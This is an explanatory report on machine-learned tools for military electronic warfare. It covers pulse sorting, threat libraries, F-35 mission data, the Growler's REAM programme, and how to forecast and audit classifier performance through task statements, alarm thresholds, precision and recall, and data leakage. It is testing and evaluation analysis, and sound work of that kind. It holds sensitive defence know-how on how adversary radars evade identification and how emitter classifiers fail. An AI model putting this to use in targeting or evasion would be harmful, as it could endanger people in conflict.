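# Forecasting and auditing AI systems in electronic warfare, and how far commanders can rely on them

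## What electronic warfare software does and where machine learning enters

Electronic warfare is military action to use the electromagnetic spectrum, to deny it to an enemy, or to protect one's own use of it. The spectrum includes the radio waves that carry voice and data and the radar pulses that detect aircraft, ships and missiles. Anything that sends out a radio or radar signal is an emitter, whether it is a missile battery's radar or the radar at a civilian airport.

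Electronic warfare has three parts. Electronic attack uses transmitted energy to stop an enemy's radars and radios from working, usually by jamming. In *Cognitive RF Systems*, the engineer Karen Zita Haigh (2026) explains that the method depends on the target: a radar detects its own echo, so jamming is meant to confuse the echo, while a radio receives someone else's transmission, so jamming overpowers it. Electronic protection defends against electronic attack, for instance by moving to another frequency. Electronic support involves receiving signals, working out what sent them and from where, and warning whoever needs to know.

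The warnings feed into command and control, which is the set of people, procedures and systems a commander uses to understand a situation and direct forces. Commanders need these warnings most in a contested environment, where an opponent jams, imitates, hides or changes signals.

For decades the software behind those warnings compared received signals with a stored list of known emitters. Armed forces now want part of the work done by learned models, whose decision rules are fitted to example data rather than written by a programmer. An enemy has every reason to change the signals such a model receives, and outsiders often cannot inspect its reasoning, data or code. It is therefore hard for a commander who must rely on one to know how well it will perform in the next fight, or whether anybody could check afterwards what it did.

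### From pulse to commander

Suppose a ground radar sends out a pulse, and an EA-18G Growler, the US Navy's jamming aircraft, flies through the beam. The Growler's ALQ-218 receiver has antennas in wingtip pods and processes signals in a pallet of electronics, according to Janes' *USN's Next Generation Jammer aims to field digital-era electronic attack* (2025). The Growler's code is secret, but receivers of this kind follow much the same steps. The signal values below are invented.

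The receiver first has to detect the pulse. A hand-written rule sets a threshold and reports anything stronger than, say, four times the background noise. Lowering the threshold makes the receiver report more noise as radar, while raising it makes the receiver miss distant radars. A learned detector, trained on many recordings of noise with and without signals, can respond to the shape of a weak signal as well as its strength. The receiver also has to choose where to listen. Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare* reported in the late 2010s that traditional receivers often scan frequencies and directions in a set order, whatever the surroundings. A learned scheduler would spend more time on the bands where unusual signals tend to appear.

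The receiver then measures each pulse, recording its frequency, width (how long it lasted), arrival time and direction, which it works out by comparing how the pulse reached different antennas. The record might read 9.3 gigahertz, 1 microsecond, time zero, bearing 040 degrees. This is mostly physics, and formulas work well for it. A learned model can use the digitised waveform itself and pick up details that the four numbers leave out. For example, small manufacturing flaws alter a transmitter's signal, and engineers hope to use those alterations to tell apart two radars of the same make. Aviation Today noted that a rule-based device might discard such data.

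A receiver over a battlefield picks up pulses from many emitters at once, so the software has to sort them by emitter. The classic method is to look for regular gaps. For example, nine pulses might arrive at 0, 150, 850, 1,000, 1,550, 2,000, 2,250, 2,950 and 3,000 microseconds. Among the 36 gaps between pairs of pulses, 700 occurs four times and 1,000 three times. Apart from 1,400, which is twice 700, no other gap occurs more than twice. So there are probably two radars, one pulsing every 1,000 microseconds from time 0 and the other every 700 from time 150. This method works less well when a radar varies its gaps on purpose, because no single gap recurs often enough to stand out. A learned sorter groups pulses by all their measurements together and can recognize patterns of variation, provided its training examples contained them.

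Then the software identifies each group. Hand-written software does this by matching the measurements against a threat library, the stored list of known emitters and their signal parameters. *Revolution of Wireless Signal Recognition for 6G* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes two older families of methods for recognising signals in general. Likelihood methods use a probability model for each candidate type *k* and choose the *k* that makes the received signal *x* most probable, the one with the largest *p*(*x* | *k*). They can be optimal, but they need a lot of computing. With feature methods, an engineer chooses measurements that distinguish the signal types and sets thresholds on them. These methods need less computing and perform nearly as well, but only for the signal types and conditions the engineer had in mind. A deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable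 weights, learns both the features and the decision rule from labelled examples.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried such a network on a small version of the problem, recognising a signal's modulation (the way its wave carries information). Paul Tilghman, the programme manager, told Aviation Today that the network beat traditional approaches at every signal-to-noise ratio, but he also called the test problems "somewhat more simple in nature". Telling AM from FM is much easier than identifying a hostile radar whose crew is trying to avoid identification.

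To produce a warning, the software must rank the emitters it has identified by how dangerous they are. A ranking rule gives each emitter type and state a fixed priority, so that a radar guiding a missile ranks above one that is only searching, and a near radar ranks above a far one. A learned ranker would predict danger from how the emitter has behaved so far, and Haigh lists intent recognition among the jobs for AI at this stage. Neither approach can easily rank an air traffic control radar that serves both airliners and a hostile air force, an example that John Thompson of the contractor Northrop Grumman gave Aviation Today.

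The crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen, with a bearing. A simple library match gives a yes or a no, and the software displays that answer. A learned classifier typically gives a score for every emitter type it was trained to recognize, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the pilot sees when the scores are, for example, 0.55 for a missile radar and 0.45 for a ferry's navigation radar.

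The software's last step is to recommend a response. Dan Kilfoyle of Raytheon summed up the existing logic for Aviation Today as "If you see this, then do that." A learned model instead estimates which countermeasure would work best against the signal at hand. Haigh counts more than a thousand controllable settings in a single transceiver, with decisions due in milliseconds or less. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* describes future jammers that would compose a new jamming programme in real time. Thompson expected crews to keep approving electronic attack, either on the spot or in advance. If they approved it in advance, they would agree that the machine may act once the probability of a correct identification passes a set level, so the classifier's score would trigger the jamming.

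Errors at one stage of this chain carry into the next. If sorting, identification and ranking were each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be right only about 86% of the time. A test of identification alone, using correctly sorted pulses, would still show 95% accuracy.

### Threat libraries and the F-35's mission data

An entry in a threat library is essentially a set of ranges with a label. The entry labeled "search radar of type X" might list a frequency of 9.2 to 9.4 gigahertz, a pulse width of 0.8 to 1.2 microseconds, and a gap between pulses of 990 to 1,010 microseconds. The radar with the 1,000-microsecond gap falls within all three ranges, so it gets that label.

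The F-35 fighter relies on laboratories to keep such a list current. Its library holds mission data files, which help pilots identify and counter threats in a particular operating area, according to Naval Aviation News' *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2025). A compilation of these files is called a mission data load. The U.S. Reprogramming Laboratory prepares the data for American jets, while Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom share one laboratory and Norway and Italy share another, both at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, as Aviation Today (2023) reported.

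How long an update takes depends on what counts as an update. The American laboratory began writing files for one major version of the jet's software in the summer of 2017, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, expected a fully verified load to take 12 to 15 months. Naval Aviation News puts the usual production time for a file at three months, though the Navy's team was faster for a Marine squadron aboard the carrier *Abraham Lincoln*. Trimble's *Rapid Electronic Warfare Update System Set For F-35 Test* says an urgent change to the library for a new radar signal takes days or weeks, and describes a plan to cut that to hours. In December 2024 the commander of the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, the Air Force unit that does this reprogramming, was still looking for tools to automate it. He had seen promising ones but was "not sold yet", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum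 Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

New mission data also has to be tested. In its report for fiscal 2020, DOT&E found that the laboratory lacked the equipment to test mission data loads under realistic stress, and that the F-35 programme office had nevertheless cut the money for flight tests of new loads. Dedicated testing then took place only in laboratories that DOT&E called inadequate. The finding is six years old and equipment may have improved since. It still matters as a baseline, because the services had little evidence of how their libraries would perform against a dense modern air defence, even though an engineer can read a library line by line. The laboratory is also a target, since a corrupted file would reach every jet that loaded it. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the entry for fiscal 2024, records that testers had begun to probe the laboratory's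 cyber defences.

### When the signal changes

A library can hold only signals that someone has already observed or worked out. Many radars now generate their waveforms in software, so an opponent can change them without touching the hardware, as Thompson pointed out to Aviation Today. In the invented example of type X, if an enemy engineer changes the gap between pulses from 1,000 to 1,300 microseconds, the radar no longer matches its library entry. The receiver then reports an unknown emitter or, worse, matches the signal to a harmless coastal radar whose entry covers 1,300. Widening the ranges would catch the altered radar, but entries would then overlap and harmless emitters would start to match as well.

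Armed forces also reserve some radar modes for war and don't transmit them in peacetime, so that nobody can record them. When a receiver first picks up such a mode, a missile may already be on its way. Haigh warns that rare modes may be lethal before anyone has observed them several times. Faster reprogramming cannot help with the first encounter, but it shortens the period in which later encounters are still a surprise.

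Learned models have the same problem, because they are also trained on past recordings. "There is not a giant repository of data on unknown radars," Chris Rappa of BAE Systems told Aviation Today. A learned model may recognise similarities between related radars that a table of ranges misses. But, as Haigh notes, it also produces an answer for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. It can therefore label an unknown emitter (one of a type absent from the training data or the library) as a known type.

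Vendors offer "adaptive" and "cognitive" systems as the remedy, but the two terms mean different things. Aviation Today describes an agile system as one that switches frequency in a predetermined sequence, and an adaptive system as one that changes its response to what it senses, but within its programming. For example, a radio that moves to the quietest of twenty channels whenever interference passes a limit is adaptive, and it will respond the same way to the same interference next week. A learning system revises the rule from experience, so its response to the same interference may change. Haigh sets out a scale from lookup tables through adaptive systems to "fully cognitive" ones, and reserves the word "cognitive" for systems that learn after deployment.

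A learned model is not necessarily a learning system in this sense, because once engineers freeze a neural network's weights, its decision rule is as fixed as a table's. Engineers may retrain the network between flights, or the system may update itself during a mission. Either change makes it a somewhat different product from the one tested earlier. A buyer who hears that a receiver "uses machine learning" should ask when the weights last changed and who or what changed them.

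### In service, in trial and on order

Public information is incomplete because much of the work is secret. In the late 2010s Thompson said the vast majority of fielded electronic support systems used lookup tables, and he expected newer techniques to supplement those tables rather than replace them. The continuing work on F-35 mission data suggests he was right about at least the newest American fighter.

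The best documented attempt to go further is the US Navy's Reactive Electronic Attack Measures programme (REAM). It aims to give the Growler machine-learning algorithms that can counter agile, adaptive and unknown hostile radars. Northrop Grumman won a contract worth more than $7.2 million to develop them (Laporta, 2018, *Northrop Grumman wins contract for REAM program*). The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* for fiscal 2020 includes funding to move the technology from naval research to the aircraft, and the target for reaching the fleet was then around 2025.

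That date has passed. In February 2025 Janes described Growler Block II, the upgrade that contains REAM, as still in development. HigherGov's *EA-18*, a summary of the Navy's fiscal 2026 budget, lists developmental and operational testing as scheduled, within a $184.9 million request for all Growler development. In March 2026 the Navy placed a $60.1 million order with Boeing for avionics and testing in the upgrade's first phase, which includes REAM. Boeing should finish that work by February 2029, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Major avionics upgrades to Navy EA-18G Growler electronic warfare (EW) jet* (2026). REAM therefore appears to be still in development and not yet in squadron use, though the order's end date doesn't establish when it will be fielded. Defense One (2026) reported in May that AI and machine learning "are said to be" a growing element of the Growler's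 electronic attack, which leaves open whether any squadron flies with them.

Machine learning for identifying emitters has reached the test-flight stage on the F-35. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a learned model had resolved ambiguities about the identity of emitters in Project Overwatch, flown from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the model was compact enough to run on the jet's own computers. On the ground, engineers used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the model on the new class within minutes and reloaded it for the next flight.

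The two figures measure different work. The three months for a mission data file include intelligence updates, fixes and design improvements, whereas the minutes are the time the model needed to learn a new class. The minutes figure also comes from the developer, whose account Breaking Defense found sparse on how the AI works. DOT&E's March 2026 report *F-35 Lightning II* records that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. New electronic warfare functions depend on upgraded hardware that starts with production lot 19 aircraft.

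The Pentagon is also seeking AI for later stages of processing, where data from many sensors are combined. In September 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, asked companies for software that identifies space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The unit wrote that existing tools struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects and to keep threat models current. The new software would combine radar and other sensor feeds with video, satellite imagery and classified intelligence reports, and would display results within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. The unit wants alerts with confidence scores, and the same scores would have to serve analysts who take part in each decision, people who only supervise, and fully automated workflows, which are very different uses.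 Proposals were due on 24 September, so these are requirements rather than features of a working system.

### Forecastability and auditability

Forecastability is how well someone can predict a system's performance in stated conditions before anyone uses it there. Auditability is how far an independent examiner can reconstruct and check what a system did, which version was running, what data it used, and why it produced that result.

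Both have counterparts in the disarmament literature. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examines "predictability" and "understandability". The idea is that a military AI system should do what people expect of it, for reasons they can understand. UNIDIR's announcement, *Mystery Machines* (2020), acknowledged that both words were significantly ambiguous when applied to such systems, and that it was not clear enough how to measure or enforce the right level of either. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, counts explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability among the dimensions of transparency.

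Forecastability is a narrower form of predictability that a tester can score. A forecast states the conditions and a rate, for example that a classifier will correctly identify 90 to 95 percent of signals against forty specified radar types at a given level of jamming. It need not predict any single output. Auditability overlaps with understandability, but the two are not the same. Even a simple rule is hard to audit if nobody kept a log. With good records, an examiner can establish that a crew had loaded last month's version of a neural network, even if the examiner doesn't understand the network's weights.

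Gaps in the record can have mundane causes. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. The maintenance software cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have historically under-reported them, according to DOT&E.

How much a crew needs explanations is disputed. The philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argued in 2024 that explanations mostly serve the engineers who design and troubleshoot a system, while soldiers need to predict its behaviour and can work well with it without fully knowing why it behaves as it does. His argument is persuasive for a pilot with seconds to react. But someone investigating a misidentification needs explanations, as an engineer does, because a crew's ability to work well with the system doesn't show what went wrong.

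A system's performance can be forecast even if the system cannot be audited. Suppose a contractor supplies a classifier in a sealed box, and an independent team runs it on 2,000 recorded signals. It gets 60 wrong, or 3 percent. Allowing for sampling error, the true error rate is probably between 2.3 and 3.8 percent. That range is a good forecast for next month if the signals come from the same mix. But the box keeps no log and the contractor will not open it, so when it labels an airliner's radar as a fighter's, nobody can find out why.

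The reverse case is an old-fashioned threat library in which every entry is readable and every match is recorded, so an examiner can redo any of its decisions by hand. Suppose it correctly identifies 97 percent of signals in known modes and none in modes the enemy has held in reserve. If a tenth of the enemy's wartime signals use reserve modes, the library gets about 87 percent right overall. If six tenths do, it gets 39 percent. The enemy chooses that share, and the library's records contain no information about it.

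## Stating the tool's task and the cost of its errors

The sealed classifier's 3 percent error rate was a good forecast only for the mix of signals in its test. Anyone forecasting how a tool will do at sea first has to write down which signals it will receive, on which platform, among how many other emitters, under what jamming and within what time limit. They also have to name the decision a person will make using the output, because an error rate that is tolerable for charting nearby shipping may be too high for launching a missile.

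An auditor also needs a written statement of the tool's task, because even perfect logs can establish only what happened, not whether it was a fault. Suppose a tool labels a new coastal radar "unknown" after three seconds. That result is correct if the task was to name forty listed types and flag everything else within five seconds, but wrong and late if the task was to name every radar within two seconds.

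In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a roadmap for Pentagon testers, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) write that a tester has to identify the tasks, measurable outcomes for them, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that support inferences across the conditions. They argue that AI doesn't change these steps but makes the usual techniques for carrying them out less effective. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) likewise requires testers to define the "operational space" and gather evidence across all of it. According to a Department of Defense page on AI testing, a system with a great many possible states can be tested comprehensively only if testers can describe its performance envelope, because they must estimate what happens between and beyond the points they test. The page adds that machine learning lacks the underlying theory that would make this easy. A written statement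 of the task and conditions is therefore necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that a test will cover everything in it.

### A sample statement

The statement below is for a threat-warning tool aboard a fictional frigate, the *Merrow*. Its figures, and all others about the ship, are illustrative.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | The principal warfare officer decides whether to launch decoys. The tool raises an alarm and cannot launch anything. |
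| Signals | Pulsed radars between 2 and 18 gigahertz, of 40 listed types, 12 of them missile seekers. The tool labels anything else "unknown". |
| Platform | *Merrow*-class frigate, mast-mounted receiver, software version 3.2, with the ship's own radars transmitting. |
| Density | Up to 150 emitters at once and 500,000 pulses per second. |
| Jamming | None, or noise from one bearing at up to ten times the strength of the signal. |
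| Time limit | Two seconds from the first pulse at the antenna to the alarm on the screen. |
| Errors without jamming | Alarms for at least 95 percent of threats and at most 3 percent of harmless signals. |
| Errors under jamming | Alarms for at least 80 percent of threats and at most 10 percent of harmless signals. |
| Cost of errors | One missed threat counts as much as 50 false alarms. |
| Outside these limits | The screen shows a warning and the crew works without the tool. |

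Each entry gives a tester something to reproduce. A laboratory can easily simulate the stated density. *Electronic Warfare Systems Test and Evaluation* (Masters, 1981), a textbook for the US Naval Test Pilot School, described one that could already simulate about 300 emitters at once and 3 million pulses per second. The time limit has a stated start and finish because "reaction time", as Masters defines it, can end either when the system identifies the threat or when jamming begins, depending on the system. The jamming entry leaves out jammers that imitate radars, so the navy has no basis for relying on the tool against them until somebody tests it on them.

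American programmes already have a document of this kind, the Operational Mode Summary/Mission Profile. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* guidance calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits of that profile, and beyond them for some systems. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds that a requirement should be testable both in principle and through a workable test programme, a check that a requirement such as "recognises all threats in all conditions" fails.

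### Detecting, identifying and ranking

Detecting a signal, identifying its emitter and ranking the threats are separate steps that each need their own measure, but people often treat them as one. Masters, for instance, defines maximum "detection range" as the greatest distance at which a system can detect, identify and locate a threat emitter. A manufacturer who measured only the greatest distance at which the signal rises above the noise would get a longer range for the same receiver.

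Scoring a tool on detection alone can hide errors that make it unusable, as happened with the US Navy's SEWIP Block 2, which upgrades the equipment that warns surface ships of anti-ship missiles and targeting radars. DOT&E found that in trials aboard the destroyer *Bainbridge* in 2014, the upgrade detected and classified threat emitters better than the older version. But it also created several tracks from a single emitter, put tracks in the wrong category and lost them after first detection. The clutter overwhelmed operators and desensitised them to potential threats, and DOT&E concluded that the upgrade would be of no operational use until the Navy fixed these faults.

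Different people may also use the different outputs, so a tool that helps one officer may be of little use to another. Hammond (2017), in the Australian defence report *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, describes the usual sequence on a warship. A combat systems officer detects, tracks and classifies contacts. The principal warfare officer helps identify them, ranks the threats and decides whether to engage. A fire control officer then carries out the engagement.

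Ranking is the hardest output to specify. Hammond sorts the evidence into capability (whether the target could do damage), intent (whether it means to) and proximity. Sensors supply much of the evidence on capability and proximity, but intent is largely a judgement. In his simplest worked example, a target has a 90 percent chance of being capable, and a capable target has a 70 percent chance of hostile intent. With a few further assumptions, the probability that it is a threat comes to 66.1 percent. If an intelligence officer estimates the chance of hostile intent at 30 percent instead of 70, the probability of a threat falls to about 34 percent, although no sensor reading has changed. Hammond prefers a more complicated method, the evidential network, partly because ordinary probabilities cannot distinguish "equally likely" from "we have no idea".

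A priority score then has to combine that probability with how much damage the threat could do and how soon. Lee and Park (2023), in *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network*, separate a threat label, a number from 0 to 1 describing how a target now stands towards the asset it endangers, from risk, the loss expected from it. Their example label falls in a straight line with distance, which suits their mathematics but would rank a nearby trawler above a distant missile. A fuller score, invented here for the *Merrow*, is

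priority = *p* × *L* × (30 / *t*)

where *p* is the probability that the emitter belongs to an attacker, *L* is the damage a hit would do on a scale of 0 to 100, and *t* is the time to impact in seconds. The last factor cannot exceed 1, so everything due within 30 seconds counts as equally urgent.

Suppose the tool correctly identifies a missile seeker, with *p* = 0.95 and *L* = 80. A single receiver picking up one signal gets a bearing but can't measure distance directly, so the tool assumes a default distance of 90 kilometres. At 300 metres per second, the missile would take 300 seconds to arrive, so it scores 7.6. A patrol boat's gun radar, with *p* = 0.6, *L* = 30 and 60 seconds to go, scores 9 and ranks above the missile. The missile is actually 9 kilometres away and 30 seconds from impact, so it should score 76. A test that checked only identification would miss this error and count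 the result as a success.

Better tracking would not remove every such error. Hammond estimates time before hit by adding the time until the target's closest point of approach to the time it would need to fly from there to the ship. The estimate is 60 seconds for an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second that will pass 5 kilometres from the ship in 40 seconds. If the pilot turns towards the ship at once, the aircraft arrives in about 45 seconds. A statement of the tool's task therefore has to specify which manoeuvre the tool should assume.

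A tester can check an identification against the radar that transmitted, but there is no comparable true ranking of threats. Masters defines prioritisation as ordering threats by criteria set beforehand, so those criteria belong in the statement of the tool's task. Roux and van Vuuren (2007), in *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support*, call threat evaluation in ground-based air defence a poorly defined process. The relevant evidence may be scattered widely in space and time, and the software must infer what a person intends. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, say the core difficulty is setting the priority of different attributes. They trained a neural network to evaluate enemy units in game scenarios by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its choices. But someone still has to make a value judgement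 when deciding what earns a reward. The Pentagon's 2024 manual also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the test procedures are not yet mature.

### When to raise an alarm

Once the tool has a probability *p* that a signal is a threat, someone must decide how high *p* has to be before the alarm sounds. Let *C*_false be the cost of a false alarm and *C*_miss the cost of a missed threat, and count correct outcomes as costing nothing. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*_false. Silence is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* × *C*_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

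*p* > *C*_false / (*C*_false + *C*_miss)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the *Merrow*'s tool should sound an alarm whenever the probability of a threat is above 1/51, or about 2 percent. It should therefore sound an alarm even for some signals that are very probably harmless.

Nobody can measure the ratio of 50 exactly, and changing it changes the threshold considerably. A ratio of 20 gives a threshold of about 5 percent, and a ratio of 200 gives 0.5 percent. The command should choose the ratio because it bears the consequences, but a developer who sets a default threshold has already chosen one for it.

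The ratio also depends on the decision. For the *Merrow*, a false alarm wastes a decoy and a minute of the officer's attention. If the same alarm fired a missile, a false one might kill an airliner's passengers. A navy that judged such a false alarm 20 times worse than a miss would need a threshold of 20/21, or about 95 percent. A signal with a 30 percent chance of being a threat would then justify decoys but not a missile. After two days of tests aboard the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* in April 2021, DOT&E's *Surface Electronic Warfare Improvement Program (SEWIP) Block 2* reported shortfalls that could reduce operators' awareness or cause unnecessary missile firings.

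The formula works only if *p* is calibrated, meaning that about 2 percent of the signals marked 2 percent turn out to be threats. A classifier that is calibrated on data in which half the signals were threats may be badly wrong at sea. If only 1 signal in 100 is a threat at sea, and nothing else differs, a score of 90 percent corresponds to a real probability of about 8 percent.

### One watch aboard the *Merrow*

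During one watch, the *Merrow*'s receiver detects 1,000 signals, of which 10 come from threats and 990 are harmless. Without jamming, the tool sounds an alarm for 95 percent of the threat signals and 3 percent of the harmless ones, which gives an average of 9.5 correct alarms and 29.7 false alarms. Jamming lowers the first rate and raises the second.

| Averages per watch (illustrative) | Without jamming | Under jamming |
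|---|---|---|
| Alarms for real threats | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 29.7 | 99 |
| All alarms | 39.2 | 107 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 24% | 7.5% |
| Missed threats | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cost, counted in false alarms | 54.7 | 199 |

Even in good conditions, about three alarms in four are false, because harmless signals outnumber threats 99 to 1. Under jamming, more than nine in ten are false. The tool is still worth having at the stated costs. A ship that never sounded an alarm would miss all 10 threats, at a cost of 500, and one that sounded an alarm for every signal would incur a cost of 990. An average alarm under jamming has a 7.5 percent chance of being real, well above the 2 percent threshold. However, this calculation assigns the same cost to every false alarm, and a crew may be slower to act on a real alarm after many false ones.

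Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of threats that trigger an alarm. The Pentagon's manual calls for both, along with accuracy and metrics tailored to the mission. Precision depends heavily on what share of the signals are threats. If a contractor tested the same tool on 500 threats and 500 harmless signals, and it again flagged 95 percent of the threats and 3 percent of the harmless signals, it would raise 475 true alarms and 15 false ones. The contractor could truthfully report 97 percent precision, even though the tool's precision at sea is 24 percent.

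Here, "false alarm rate" means the share of harmless signals that the tool reports as threats, which is 3 percent on a calm watch. Masters uses the phrase for how often false warnings occur, which would be about seven an hour over a four-hour watch.

### How a poor statement gives itself away

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of the *Merrow*'s tool. Without jamming, the tool handles about 970 of the 1,000 signals correctly, so a brochure might describe it as "97 percent accurate". But a tool that never sounded an alarm would score 99 percent, because 990 of the signals are harmless. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommends that programme offices work out the metrics with testers and operators.

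An accuracy figure is just as hard to use when it comes without test conditions. The same tool's accuracy falls to 90 percent under jamming, which the brochure doesn't mention. Official verdicts can have the same gap. *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Pentagon's testers judged the F-15's new electronic warfare suite operationally effective but lacked adequate data to assess its electronic attack. They didn't have realistic threats in the open-air tests and hadn't collected comparison data from flights without the suite. A commander who knew only the verdict might rely on the jamming as much as on the warnings. The 2021 SEWIP tests similarly covered only a subset of congested and contested signal conditions. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 entry on SEWIP reported a three-year delay in completing follow-on testing and no effectiveness tests that year.

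The easiest omission to overlook is the decision, including who makes it and with what help. During the 2014 trials aboard the *Bainbridge*, the operators were poorly trained, so the test team set up their displays and pointed out which threats needed identification. DOT&E judged that this help had unduly influenced some of the results. Those results partly measured the performance of the testers, who would not be aboard in a war.

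## Checking the data the model learned from

The *Merrow*'s statement lists 40 types of radar, 12 of them missile seekers. To learn to recognise them, a model needs labelled recordings of every type. A tester should examine those recordings first, partly because anyone with clearance can read a list of them with their dates, places and receivers, while nobody can read much from a neural network's weights. A fault in the data can also escape every later test, because a model trained and tested on signals from the same flawed collection can repeat the flaw and still get a high score.

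Recordings of enemy radars are scarce because crews seldom switch on a missile seeker where a foreign ship can detect it. A navy collects most of its recordings in peacetime, often from far away, and keeps them secret, so few outsiders can check them.

The labels in the training data are often inferences. Engineers on a test range know which transmitter they switched on, but an analyst may label a signal recorded at sea "type X" because it came from the direction of a port where a satellite photographed a type X radar a month earlier. Zurn and Arndt (2023) write in *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* that recorded electronic warfare data often carry no labels, and that analysts cannot always match a signal to an American, enemy or commercial source. They cite an estimate that generating, labelling and curating data takes 80 percent of the effort of building an AI system.

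Secrecy also limits the public evidence. Few radar recordings are open to researchers, so most of the experiments below use Wi-Fi equipment, drones or laboratory radios. These experiments show how data can mislead a tester, but their accuracy figures don't predict how accurately any navy's receiver would perform.

### Four datasets and who may see them

The Department of Defense's 2024 manual divides data into four sets.

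| Dataset | What it is for | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers fit the model to it | Developers and testers |
| Validation | Developers use it to choose settings, such as the size of the network | Developers and testers |
| Test | Both sides measure the finished model on it | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers measure operational performance on it | Testers and a "trusted agent" who helps them maintain the test data |

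The validation set comes from the same population of signals as the training set, and the ordinary test set may too. A good score on either shows that the model can handle more signals like those it was trained on.

Developers must not see the independent test set, because even an honest developer who uses a test repeatedly can end up with a misleadingly high score. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a classifier, each right 90 percent of the time, and tries them all on the same 400 signals. Some will score above 90 percent by chance, and if their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 93 percent. If the developer submits that version, it will still be right only 90 percent of the time on new signals.

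Testers, however, do need to see the training data, because otherwise they cannot tell which of their test signals are new to the model. In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesize that this access would also reduce the number of samples a test needs. Their early trials used football footage and small drones as stand-ins for a military system.

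The manual requires the independent set to contain familiar signals, new ones unlike the training data, and possibly spurious or erroneous inputs. Familiar signals alone would leave out the conditions in which the crew most needs a forecast. For the *Merrow*, the new cases might include a listed seeker with altered pulse gaps, a receiver of a different make and some unknown emitters. Testers should score the new cases separately, because a good average can hide failure on them. The threat library, for example, got 87 percent right overall but recognised no reserve modes.

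The manual also says that the independent set must have "no common instance" with the other three. Taken literally, that rule is too weak, because a developer could cut a one-minute recording into sixty pieces, train on fifty and hand over the other ten as the independent set. No piece would appear twice, but all sixty would have the same background and echoes and come from the same receiver.

### When the model learns the recording

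Leakage is the presence in the training data of information that gives away answers in the test. With radio signals it usually comes from the recording conditions. A simple description of a received signal *r* is

*r* = *g*(*h* × *f*(*x*) + *n*)

where *x* is the waveform the transmitter was designed to send, *f* is the distortion its own hardware adds, *h* is the effect of the path through the air (the "channel"), *n* is noise, and *g* is the distortion added by the receiver. A tester wants the model to learn *x* and *f*. If the developer recorded each emitter in a different place, *h* predicts the label just as well, and it may be much easier to detect. *Gauge-Invariant Bilinear Deep Unfolding for Cross-Domain Specific Emitter Identification* (2026) puts a transmitter's own flaws at between about one three-hundredth and one ten-thousandth of the power of its main signal, whereas echoes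 can be as strong as that signal. It reports accuracy losses of 30 to 70 percent when networks trained on a single day's recordings meet other days, rooms or receivers.

In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) measured the effect on DroneRF, a public collection of drone radio signals. The task was to distinguish two drone models, using four recordings of each. Shulman used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1 for each class, then averages the scores. When segments of the same recordings appeared in both the training and test data, macro-F1 was 0.74. When Shulman held out whole recordings for testing, it fell to 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

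Cutting recordings into more segments doesn't help, as Shulman's simulation shows. It used 16 recordings, each cut into 50 segments, with 20 measurements per segment. Only one measurement differed between the two classes, and the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65 percent. The other 19 varied from recording to recording for reasons unrelated to the class. A theorem by Thomas Cover gives the probability that a linear rule can separate *N* recordings by label using *p* such irrelevant measurements. Unless the recordings happen to line up in a special way, the probability is 1 when *N* is no larger than *p* and one half when *N* is twice *p*. With 16 recordings and 19 irrelevant measurements, a linear rule can therefore always fit the labels by memorising the recordings. When the differences between recordings were large, Shulman's classifier scored 100 percent on a random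 split but about 50 percent on new recordings. Testers should ask developers how many independent recordings they have, because "800 samples" may come from only 16 recordings.

### Another day, another receiver

The standard early study is *Exposing the Fingerprint* by Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues (2020). They collected more than seven terabytes of Wi-Fi signals from 20 radios with identical circuitry. The recordings spanned several days and were made through cables, in an echo-free chamber and in an ordinary environment. They then tested neural networks on signals from the same day as the training data and from a different day. The wireless channel cut accuracy from 85 percent to 9 percent, close to guessing. On a DARPA dataset covering thousands of Wi-Fi devices and aircraft transponders, accuracy fell from 30 to 17 percent because of the channel. Equalisation, which estimates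 the channel's effect and reverses it, raised accuracy by up to 23 percent when there were many devices.

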